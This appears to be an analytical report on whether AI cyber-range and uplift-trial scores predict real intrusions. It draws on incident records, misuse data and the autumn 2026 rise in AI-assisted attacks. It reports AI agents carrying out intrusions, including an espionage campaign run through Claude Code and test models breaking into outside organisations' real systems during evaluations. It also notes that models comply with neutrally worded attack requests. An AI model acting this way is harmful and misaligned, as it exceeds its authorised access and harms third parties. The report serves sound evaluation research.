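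Half of the people with AI access in the RAND trial had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards on, unlike the biology trial. A developer wants to know the uplift without safeguards when deciding whether a new model needs them, and the uplift both with and without them when deciding whether existing safeguards are good enough. A trial with three groups (no model, model with safeguards, model without safeguards) would measure both in the same population.

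Other evidence suggests that experts gain more than novices. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of an in-person contest, found that experts gave the models more precise instructions and that novices' poor instructions led to errors, which may explain the difference. But Hack The Box's contest was open to anyone, and teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the less skilled teams that chose AI may already have been weaker than those that didn't. RAND's larger gain for novices was also uncertain, so it remains unclear who benefits more.

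The trial's finding of little uplift was out of date before RAND published it in May. RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge. People in the original trial had eight hours and used earlier models as chatbots, and they almost always failed the harder challenges.

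But the second study included no novices. If everyone could install and start the agent, uplift on the hardest challenges would now be close to 100 percentage points. RAND acknowledges that some non-technical people would still find installation daunting, but it did not measure how many. An evaluator could find out fairly quickly by recruiting novices the same way as before, giving them the agent and the old challenges, and comparing their results with those of the original group without AI. People without AI have probably not become much better at these tasks within a year, so the old control group may still be usable, although the comparison would no longer be randomised.

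Such a trial would still measure uplift against targets that nobody defends. A novice who can start an agent but cannot tell that it has set off an alarm may succeed on every undefended challenge and fail within 20 minutes at an organisation like the water utility. Measuring uplift against defended targets would require adding two groups to the trial, one with the model and one without, to attack a network whose security staff do not know which attackers have AI.

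## Designing a comparison between scores and incidents

Cyber ranges, exercises on live networks and uplift trials all measure attacks that a tester arranged. To find out whether the scores predict harm to real victims, an evaluator has to compare them with outcomes that no tester controls, such as recorded intrusions. Employers have long checked recruitment tests this way, and security researchers check forecasts of which software flaws attackers will use. AI cyber tests have no comparable record, and several features of the incident data make it hard to build one.

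### Concurrent and predictive designs

In a predictive design, the evaluator records the scores first and collects the criterion later. An employer might test all applicants, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores with job performance a year later. In a concurrent design, the evaluator collects both at about the same time. For example, an employer might test existing staff and compare their scores with their latest appraisals.

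A concurrent study of cyber tests would run models already on the market through a cyber range, then count the intrusions linked to each over the past six months. It could be finished in weeks, but the evaluator would already know which models criminals favoured and might unintentionally pick a range on which those models do well. Today's harness may also make an old model perform better than attackers could at the time. A predictive study, which records scores before counting later intrusions, takes longer but matches the situation of a developer deciding on a release, who has the score and does not yet know the outcome.

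Either design can produce a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between the scores and the criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in the criterion that a straight-line relationship with the scores accounts for. If the coefficient is 0.4, the scores account for 16% of the variance in incidents between models.

Forecasts can correlate strongly with outcomes and still be much too high or too low. If an evaluator predicted ten times the true number of intrusions for every model, the correlation would still be perfect. Developers' thresholds mostly describe absolute levels, so an evaluator also needs to check calibration, for example whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

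### When the criterion is at fault

A low coefficient may result from a flaw in the criterion rather than in the test. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists four such flaws that psychologists have looked for since 1950.

Criterion deficiency means that the criterion omits part of the outcome, as when a count of reported intrusions omits those that nobody noticed. Criterion contamination means that the criterion includes something extraneous. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. An investigator who has read that a model got the top score on a cyber range might be quicker to blame it for an ambiguous intrusion. The scores would then agree with the incident count partly because they had influenced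 it. Having people who don't know the scores classify the incidents prevents this.

The other two faults are in how outcomes are counted and combined. The units may be unequal, as when an intrusion at a bakery counts the same as one at a hospital. The weights may also be wrong when an evaluator combines several outcomes, such as stolen records and days of lost work, into one figure. SIOP recommends using multiple criteria where possible, which for cyber tests could mean reporting intrusions, stolen records and days of lost work separately.

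### A forecast that researchers check every month

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) shows what a good comparison requires. It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) developed its third version with more than 170 specialists and describe it in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*.

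They count any recorded attempt to exploit the flaw, even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The data come from four organisations that together run hundreds of thousands of sensors. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded 6.4 million observations, each a flaw and a day on which someone tried to exploit it. These covered 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws (6.4%). NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a similar figure of 5% from an earlier study.

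Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to 31 October 2022. They scored every flaw using what was known on 1 December, then compared the scores with the exploitation attempts recorded over 30 days. If a company had repaired only the flaws scoring 0.36 or more, 78.5% of the flaws it repaired would have been ones that attackers tried to exploit that month, and it would have repaired 67.8% of all the flaws they tried to exploit. With the best cut-off on the standard severity scale, those figures would have been 6.5% and 32.3%.

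Jacobs and colleagues also tested calibration and found that the predicted and observed rates matched closely. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.0162. They call this very low, but a low score is easy to get when the event is rare. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 flaws that December, about 4% of the total, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. The EPSS score was roughly 60% lower. Anyone evaluating AI models would need the same kind of baseline, because if few models are ever involved in an incident, someone who always predicts "none" will usually be right.

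The choice of criterion makes a large difference. At the start of December 2022, CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited contained only 5.9% of the flaws that the sensors detected attackers trying to exploit that month. *Ties at the Top* (2026) notes that the catalogue's dates show when CISA listed a flaw, not when exploitation began. The study counts a prediction as successful only if CISA listed the flaw after the forecast was made, and it excludes flaws that were already listed by then.

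The sensors behind EPSS detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and most sit at the edge of a network, where they detect little of what happens to industrial or medical equipment. They can't distinguish attackers from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues doubt that research accounts for much of the activity. *Empirical Foundation*, from Empirical Security, the company that now maintains EPSS, acknowledges that "no observed activity" means only that its sensors detected none. Outsiders can download the scores, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that the underlying data and code are not public, so nobody else can fully repeat the check.

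Even a forecast with this much data needs regular revision. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the third version became slightly less accurate over two years. The fourth version added malware and endpoint detections to the outcome it predicts, which probably changed how many flaws scored above a given cut-off, according to the company's follow-up post, *EPSS*. The company therefore compared the fourth and fifth versions on the same data from May 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fourth scored 0.514 and the fifth 0.633, where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect forecast 1.

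### Five steps for a cyber test

An evaluator could adapt the procedure to AI models as follows:

1. Fix the criterion before seeing the outcomes. It might be "intrusions in which the attacker controlled at least one server and investigators found direct evidence that a named model helped".
2. Choose the unit of comparison, which could be a model, an attack technique or a month.
3. Record the prediction as a number, with the date, the model version, the harness, the token budget and the safeguards in force. For example, "between 10 and 30 such intrusions in the six months after release". An outside body should hold a copy that nobody can alter.
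4. Allow for delay. Attackers need time to adopt a model, and investigators need time to discover what they did with it.
5. Compare the prediction with the outcome, and with what a simpler rule would have predicted.

The unit of comparison (models, attack techniques or months) determines what the comparison can show. Comparing models matches the release decision most closely, but there may be only ten with usable data. Comparing techniques would test whether attackers use models most for the kinds of attack that models do best in tests. This could show whether a test covers the right abilities, but it would help little in judging which model is dangerous. Comparing months provides more data points, but scores and incidents have both tended to rise, and any two quantities that rise steadily over a year will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. An evaluator using months should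 at least compare the changes from one month to the next.

Empirical Security's documentation for a sister model to EPSS describes a useful precedent for the third step. The company computes each day's inputs as of midnight, using only information available by then, and never overwrites old records, so it can reconstruct the information the system had on any past date. An AI evaluator who overwrote an old score after improving the harness would lose the prediction that the study was meant to test.

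Differences in release date can distort the comparison between models. If an evaluator counts all incidents known by December, a model released in January will look worse than an equally misused one released in July, because attackers have had longer to use it and investigators have had longer to discover the incidents. The evaluator should count only incidents that began within a fixed period after each model's release, and should allow the same additional time for reports on each model.

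The simplest baseline for the fifth step is the number of users, because a popular model will appear in more incidents than an obscure one of equal ability. Range scores improve the forecast only if, combined with user numbers, they predict incidents better than user numbers alone.

### Why AI scores have no comparable record

EPSS works partly because each flaw has a catalogue number, which a sensor can log whenever it recognises an attempt. Intrusions have no such label identifying the AI model that assisted them. EPSS also covers more than 318,000 flaws, while there are only a few dozen leading AI models. Developers rarely publish forecasts that anyone could check. An announcement that a model "has reached our high threshold" includes no estimate of how many intrusions to expect, or by when. The tests also change quickly as models become too capable for them, so few scores can be compared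 over several years.

**Attribution.** Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), from a security company with more than 625,000 customers, says that in many incidents AI assistance leaves no trace in monitoring data, and that the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can demonstrate. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but AI use is hard to detect. If a model helps someone write a program the day before an attack, the victim's logs may show only the program.

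Counting all attacks, with or without evidence of AI, avoids this problem but makes it harder to tell what AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that incident reports rarely allow confident attribution, since a rise in attacks could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. It still judges AI "very likely" to have contributed to the recent growth in deceptive messages and deepfakes, partly because AI is clearly capable of producing them. Such judgements are reasonable in a general assessment of the evidence, but they would contaminate a criterion built on them, because investigators would be using what models can do to decide which incidents to attribute to AI.

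Incident records mostly contain attacks that succeeded or did enough damage to be noticed. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate, which is what a cyber range score measures. Twenty intrusions could come from 25 attempts by a very capable model or 10,000 attempts by a poor one.

Many successful attacks are also missing from incident records. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 analysis, cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Underreporting distorts a comparison less if it affects all models equally. But suppose one model contributes to 100 intrusions at large companies, which report half of them, and another contributes to 300 at small firms, which report a tenth. The records would show 50 intrusions for the first model and 30 for the second, so the first would appear more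 harmful even though the second contributed to three times as many.

Safeguards added in response to a high score can make a valid test look like a poor predictor of incidents. Suppose model A scores 80 on a cyber range and model B scores 40. A's developer responds with strict refusals and bans suspicious accounts, while B's does little. Six months later, investigators have linked A to 5 intrusions and B to 20. The higher score is now associated with fewer incidents, even though the test ranked the two models' capabilities correctly, because A's developer acted on the score.

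Counting attempts, as EPSS does, solves part of this problem. A refused request is still evidence that someone tried to use the model, so developers should record blocked requests as well as completed attacks. But attackers who expect a refusal may never send the request. An evaluator could instead study open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines with the safeguards removed. The outcome would then depend less on what the developer did after the test, but no provider would have logs of their use.

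### Who can see attackers' use of AI

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies six sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI and considers whether each will last. The sources differ greatly in how well they could serve as a criterion.

| Source | Who holds it | Value as a criterion | Why it may deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developers, governments, testing organisations | None, since these are the scores to be checked | Models outgrow the tests |
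| Defenders' searches for flaws | Security companies and developers | Low, as another measure of ability | Commercial interests affect what holders publish |
| Open-source attack tools | Anyone | Low, showing the least that attackers can do | Makers may sell or withhold new tools |
| Criminal forums | Researchers who monitor them | Some, for adoption, but rarely tied to a particular attack | Criminals may move to private channels |
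| Investigations after attacks | Victims and the firms they hire | High for harm, but AI's part is often unclear | Attackers may get better at hiding AI use |
| Developers' usage logs | Each developer, for its own users | High for use, lower for what happened to victims | Attackers may switch to models they run themselves |

Of these sources, only developers and victims provide much direct evidence of AI use in particular attacks. A developer can see what a user asked for but may not know whether the attack worked, and the victim, who knows what happened, may not know which model was involved, if any. Combining their evidence gives the fullest picture. Google does this by matching its Gemini logs with evidence from real incidents.

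An attacker can use one company's model to gather information and another's to write programs, so that neither developer sees the whole attack. The incident total may then count the attack twice or miss it entirely. Developers also choose which findings to publish, and a company that looks harder for misuse will report more of it than a less careful competitor with the same amount of misuse.

According to the analysis, attackers are likely to leave monitored services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Any of these could make the incident record misleading. If a developer tightened its safeguards, recorded misuse of its model would fall by the same amount whether attackers gave up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

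The analysis proposes an exchange where governments would combine evidence from developers, cloud companies and others to limit the loss. It also suggests honeypots to attract attacks by AI agents and draw out information about them. These would be the nearest equivalent to the EPSS sensors because they would record both failed and successful attacks, whether or not victims were willing to report them. They would still miss attackers who choose their targets carefully and people who use a model only to prepare an attack.

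### What ten models can show

Missing and misattributed incidents make an incident count less reliable. Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences rather than chance.

Suppose that models contribute to an average of 50 intrusions each over some period, and that the underlying rates differ between models with a standard deviation of 10. Real differences then produce a variance of 100. Chance adds about 50, since random counts have a variance roughly equal to their average. A complete count would therefore have a reliability of 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67. If investigators recognise a random third of the intrusions, the real variance falls to about 11 and the chance variance to about 17, so reliability drops to 0.4. If they recognise intrusions involving some models more reliably than others, the errors are no longer random and this calculation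 doesn't cover them.

Random error in either measure brings the expected coefficient closer to zero, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Measurement error in test scores and incident counts can make a strong relationship between ability and harm look modest. If the true correlation is 0.7, the test has a reliability of 0.8 and the incident counts have a reliability of 0.4, the expected observed correlation is 0.7 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.40.

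With ten models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. This result would be compatible with a test that predicts harm very well, not at all, or weakly in the wrong direction. A study of this size would have only about a 20% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, so failing to find one would be very weak evidence against the test. To raise that chance to 80%, the evaluator would need about 48 models, or 14 with perfect measures of both ability and harm.

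An evaluator can reverse the attenuation formula and divide 0.40 by 0.57 to recover the 0.7, but must also divide the ends of the interval by 0.57. The interval then runs from about −0.5 to well above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the correction adds no certainty. For a release decision, it is better to correct only for errors in the incident counts, which gives about 0.63, because the developer has to act on the score it has, including the errors in it.

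Two further problems make ten models less informative than they seem. Several may be successive versions from the same developer, with similar abilities and users. Developers may also withhold the highest-scoring models, which narrows the range of scores to compare. If the scores of released models have half the spread of scores across all models, a correlation of 0.7 across all models would fall to about 0.44 among the released ones, even with perfect measurement.

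Better incident data would help more than a better test. In the example, a perfectly reliable test would raise the expected coefficient only from 0.40 to 0.44. Raising the reliability of the incident counts to 0.8 would increase it from 0.40 to 0.56, and the evaluator would then need about 23 models instead of 48.

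## What the incident records of 2025 and 2026 show

No comparison of range scores with incidents has yet followed all five steps. The available records are partial. They consist of one developer's banned accounts, one security company's collection of malicious software, two well-known intrusions, and government statements from autumn 2026. They still help show whether attackers have begun to do what the tests indicate models can do.

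### Why capability was a poor guide to phishing

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, Cisco, January 2025) argued that research papers were treating a model's success on security tasks as direct evidence of danger, without examining whether attackers would use the ability or how much damage it would do.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write such messages well. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, a sudden drop when a provider of free web addresses closed, and fairly stable numbers after that. They infer that writing the messages was probably not what limited the attackers.

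One proposal is to assess a specific misuse by its frequency and its impact. Frequency depends partly on the model's ability, which benchmarks estimate. It also depends on whether the model cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many victims at once, is easy for unskilled people to use, and gets past existing defences at least as well as older methods. Impact depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

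Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the framework to chatbots used as attackers' assistants, with 100 questions that an attacker might ask during an operation. Three leading models of the time agreed to answer 90% to 99% of the questions and got 33% to 55% right. The researchers judged the risk moderate, lower than capability alone might suggest, because the answers sped up people who were already skilled and did little for anyone else.

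The phishing evidence is out of date. The counts end in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since judged AI very likely to have contributed to growth in deceptive messages. The counts also measure reported attacks, not how many victims lost money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda named two developments that would raise their estimate of the risk: an open-weight model without safety training that answered their questions much more accurately, and freely available tools that automate the later stages of an attack. A free tool covering those stages appeared in July 2026. Anyone could check the other condition by asking a current open-weight model the same 100 questions.

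Their general argument that a test score doesn't measure adoption or impact is still as strong, but their low estimate of adoption needs checking against newer records.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

The most detailed record of adoption is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 recorded actions to 482 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

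Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 69% used the model to develop attack tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a network, and such movement made up 0.7% of all recorded actions. The share of actions is much smaller than the share of accounts because accounts averaged about 17 recorded actions each, and even in those 54 accounts, few actions involved movement.

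In the second half of the year, attackers' use of AI shifted towards the later stages of attacks. Records of finding accounts on a compromised network rose by 8.9% and those of automated data removal by 6.2%, while records of developing tools fell by 12% and those of phishing by 8.6%. The fall in phishing fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's suspicion that writing messages was never where attackers most needed help. But the shift was small, and Guru and colleagues describe the concentration on early stages as stable over the year.

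Guru and colleagues place more emphasis on the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher, which rose from about 33% to 56%. The rating adds up points for the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. They explain in a note on the formula that it measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share above a cut-off can also jump when the underlying scores rise only a little. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of 6 points on the 100-point scale would produce the whole increase. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed.

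The sample is good evidence that some attackers use a model in a particular way, but weaker evidence of which uses are most common, because Anthropic had to notice an account before banning it, and the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to classify. A request for malicious software stands out, while a request to list the accounts on a network could come from any administrator. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that models agreed to neutrally worded requests far more often than to requests that revealed the attacker's purpose. The true share of late-stage use could therefore be higher than 6.5%.

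Like Google's records of misuse, the sample covers only what one company could see, so it can't show how many attackers use AI. It also has no comparison group of attackers without AI, so it can't measure uplift.

### The stages observed and the stages tested

AISI's ranges concentrate on the part of an attack for which the attackers in these accounts used the model least.

| Part of an attack | Share of the 832 accounts using the model for it | Coverage in AISI's ranges |
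|---|---|---|
| Developing tools beforehand | 69% | Only tools the model builds during the attack |
| Evading defences | 84.4% | Little: nobody watches, and alerts carry no penalty |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% | Part of the goal in The Last Ones |
| Gaining greater privileges, or causing damage | 22.5% | Greater privileges are the goal in Zero Energy |
| Moving to other machines | 6.5% | Central |

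The attackers' preference for preparation makes economic sense. In the cost estimates described earlier, Google's security experts attributed the largest share of an attack's cost to preparing tools. A test of how much a model helps prepare tools would be closer to typical misuse than a cyber range is.

Typical misuse isn't necessarily the most harmful, though. The 54 accounts that used the model to move between machines had an average risk rating of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk account. A range therefore tests a rare but serious use. That is defensible for a release decision about severe harm, as long as nobody presents the range as representative of ordinary cybercrime.

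The accounts end in March 2026, the month before AISI first reported a model finishing The Last Ones. During the period covered, models usually stalled partway through a simulated intrusion, so it is unsurprising that few attackers relied on them for a real one. This mildly supports the ranges' validity, but it doesn't test what happens once models can finish. Anthropic could test that by repeating the analysis for the following year with the same selection rules. If range results carry over to attackers' behaviour, the share of accounts using models to move between machines should rise well above 6.5%. Anthropic could publish that prediction before looking at the data.

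### Twelve malware samples on defended machines

Some of the best counter-evidence comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples of malicious software with some connection to AI. Only 12 (3%) appeared on customers' protected machines, and the company's products blocked all 12. Most of the others were research demonstrations, samples that organisations used to test their own defences, or ordinary malicious software with an AI company's name attached.

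The Unit 42 study is useful evidence against treating the number of samples in public collections as a number of attacks. It is much weaker evidence about the danger in late 2026, because its data from customers' machines cover only December 2024 to June 2025. Unit 42 published the study more than a year after that period ended.

The 3% is also a share of samples rather than attacks, so it can understate AI's role. One fake recipe application reached more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts, but it counts as one sample. The figure can also overstate AI's role, because AI played a slight part in some of the 12. Unit 42 included one of them because it arrived alongside AI-branded bait.

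The perfect blocking record is limited evidence that existing defences work. As with the twelve runs on Zero Energy, the true rate could be as low as 74%, and seven of the twelve samples were variants of a single program, so they are far from independent trials. The researchers also started from samples that someone had already identified, so a program that nobody had recognised would have been missing from the list of 405, along with any machines it had infected. Palo Alto Networks sells the products in question, which gives it a reason to stress their effectiveness.

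A larger gap between this study and the tests is that Unit 42's count would miss many attacks in which an AI agent issues the commands itself, because such attacks need not leave behind a file that anyone would label AI malware. In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the account holders misused Claude Code, a tool that can run commands itself.

Other records also suggested little change before autumn 2026. In an earlier analysis, Unit 42 saw no meaningful shift in attackers' capabilities and thought media coverage exaggerated AI's role. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* describes attackers relying on familiar methods. In Britain, nationally significant incidents had held fairly steady at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), which reported on a speech given that April. Familiar methods and steady totals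 are compatible with attackers using AI to do the same work faster, but they count against any claim that the capabilities behind rising test scores had already produced a visible wave of serious intrusions.

### Two intrusions as proof of possibility

Two cases show that AI systems can break into real networks.

Anthropic reported the first of these incidents in November 2025. An espionage group had built a harness around Claude Code and used it to compromise government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. According to Guru and colleagues, people chose the strategy, while the AI surveyed the targets, broke in, spread through the victims' systems and gathered documents. It adapted to unexpected systems. People directed the final exfiltration of the data, so the attack was not fully autonomous.

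At that time no model had finished even The Last Ones. A developer would have been wrong to cite failures on that range as proof that attackers could not use its model for serious intrusions. The attackers had skilled people to set direction and a harness built for the purpose, both of which the range left out. AISI lists the missing human helper as a reason its results may understate the danger, and this campaign shows that the omission can matter.

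The campaign also gives some support for testing whole attacks. It used 30 of the catalogued techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several accounts rated low risk used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's greater danger to how its harness linked the steps. A cyber range tests this linking, while a question set or a collection of short tasks would have measured only the individual steps.

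The other case, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models, was one of several such incidents. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. They usually got in by basic means, such as reusing login details left exposed.

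In these intrusions, some models found openings in outside organisations' systems that nobody had planted for them. This counters the objection that models succeed on cyber ranges only because the builders plant a way in. The intrusions also used basic methods, which suggests that a model can do damage without the abilities that the hardest ranges demand. A model's failure on Zero Energy would therefore be weak evidence that a carelessly run company is safe from it.

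Neither case shows what an ordinary criminal could achieve, because the espionage group was highly capable and OpenAI's agents had the resources of a leading developer.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), but gave no figure. Attackers were combining attack software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the activity was noisy, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

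Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that the attacks targeted internet-facing services. Some caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further activity by agents or people.

The FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, a free AI attack tool. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that attackers had been using it since August. The warning coincided with outages at airports, banks and Microsoft, but officials have not linked any of them to the tool, so counting them as AI incidents could mislead an evaluator.

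On 5 December, the FBI issued a wider notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which dates AI-enabled campaigns against several critical sectors to "at least October 2026". (A presidential order now requires the term "super intelligence" for AI.) The notice gives no number of incidents. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

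Only Japan has published monthly figures. Its Personal Information Protection Commission compiled them in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent data leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of leaks affecting over a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
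| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The daily rate in early October was about five times September's. There were only 1,256 reports in the entire previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

The increase is hard to interpret for several reasons. The table counts each report in the month when the Commission received it, which may be later than the intrusion. When a company has handed its data to a contractor, both may report the same event, so one break-in at a contractor with many clients could produce dozens of reports. The figures are preliminary and exclude finance and telecommunications. An alert that the Commission published on 7 October about responding to large-scale leaks may also have led companies to look for intrusions and report them.

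More diligent reporting probably can't explain the whole increase. It would mainly add small leaks, since companies are less likely to overlook the loss of a million people's records. The daily number of reported leaks on that scale rose about eightfold, faster than the total. Duplicate reports could still account for part of that rise.

The Japanese table gives numbers but doesn't record whether the attackers used AI. News reports do link the attacks to AI. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026) says that AI tools powered many of them, and *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) describes an intense wave of AI-powered attacks. *Three Japan-Focused Cyberattacks Show How Hackers Use AI* (Paganini, 2026) finds that AI helped attackers work on a larger scale, but that they still depended on old systems and weak security. The British and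 American statements identify AI but give no numbers, so neither they nor the Japanese table show how many attacks involved it.

### How the timing fits the tests

A model first took over a weakly defended range in April 2026, and open-weight models caught up some months later. Attacks also rose that year, but the timing alone does not show that more capable models caused the rise.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the shorter lag also applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. The NCSC dates the rise to September, which falls within that period.

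The fit is less impressive than it looks, because a four-month window is easy to hit and would extend to February 2027 with the older lag. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos's unusually large jump. The strongest open-weight model in its study was GLM-5.2, released in June. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until it stalled at step 11 of 32. Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July, may have been better. But if attackers were using something like GLM-5.2, the rise came from models that could not finish the range, so finishing it was not the threshold that mattered.

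Zero Energy's results came too late to have predicted the rise. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 December.

The test results match the kind of attack better than the timing. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems, and the autumn attacks succeeded through known weaknesses that good practice would have removed. AI attackers were noisy in tests against defenders, and the NCSC found that the real ones were noisy too. But much of what the NCSC described was breaking in from the internet, a stage that AISI's ranges skip or, in Zero Energy's case, did not properly test.

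### Prediction or coincidence

In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The agency later reported a rise close to what it had predicted. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months.

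These forecasts are a credit to the forecasters, but neither gives a number of attacks or derives its prediction from a range score. The NCSC both made a forecast and later judged whether attacks had risen. Staff who expect AI-assisted attacks may be more likely to classify ambiguous cases as AI-assisted, which would contaminate the criterion.

The agency's own observations changed between September and late November. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin again wrote that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced a rise that had begun in September. The statements may concern different things, since attacks with AI can increase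 while the total stays level, or the evidence may have taken two months to reach the people making the statements. A study that ended on 3 November could have concluded that the tests had raised a false alarm.

At least four other explanations fit the same months.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that the free tool ARTEX came out in July and that attackers were misusing it within weeks. Its publishers' page disappeared on 8 October, but a later count found 8,427 exposed control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to researchers. Because ARTEX is a harness, its release could have increased attacks even if models had stopped improving in the spring.

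At advertised rates, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much weaker on The Last Ones, but an attacker who can try thousands of poorly protected targets may not need a strong model.

Some of the apparent rise in AI-assisted attacks could be due to investigators recognising a larger share of them. The FBI has published signs that investigators can use to distinguish ARTEX from other AI activity. Earlier attackers who used a chatbot to prepare left no such signs. Better recognition would not affect Japan's totals, which count all unauthorised access.

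News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that AI removed the language barrier that had protected Japanese companies from foreign attackers. This might explain why Japan suffered so badly, but it doesn't explain a fivefold jump within weeks very well, because models were good at translating Japanese long before October.

The free tool and the lower prices help attackers only if the model can do the work, so they are not really alternatives to AI capability. They correspond to three of the four adoption factors in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework: lower cost, larger scale and easier access. The fourth, evading defences, seems to have been missing, because the activity was noisy. The framework accounts for the autumn's attacks better than a range score does, because it explains why attacks could rise without any new kind of weakness and why the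 rise might follow a tool's release more closely than a model's.

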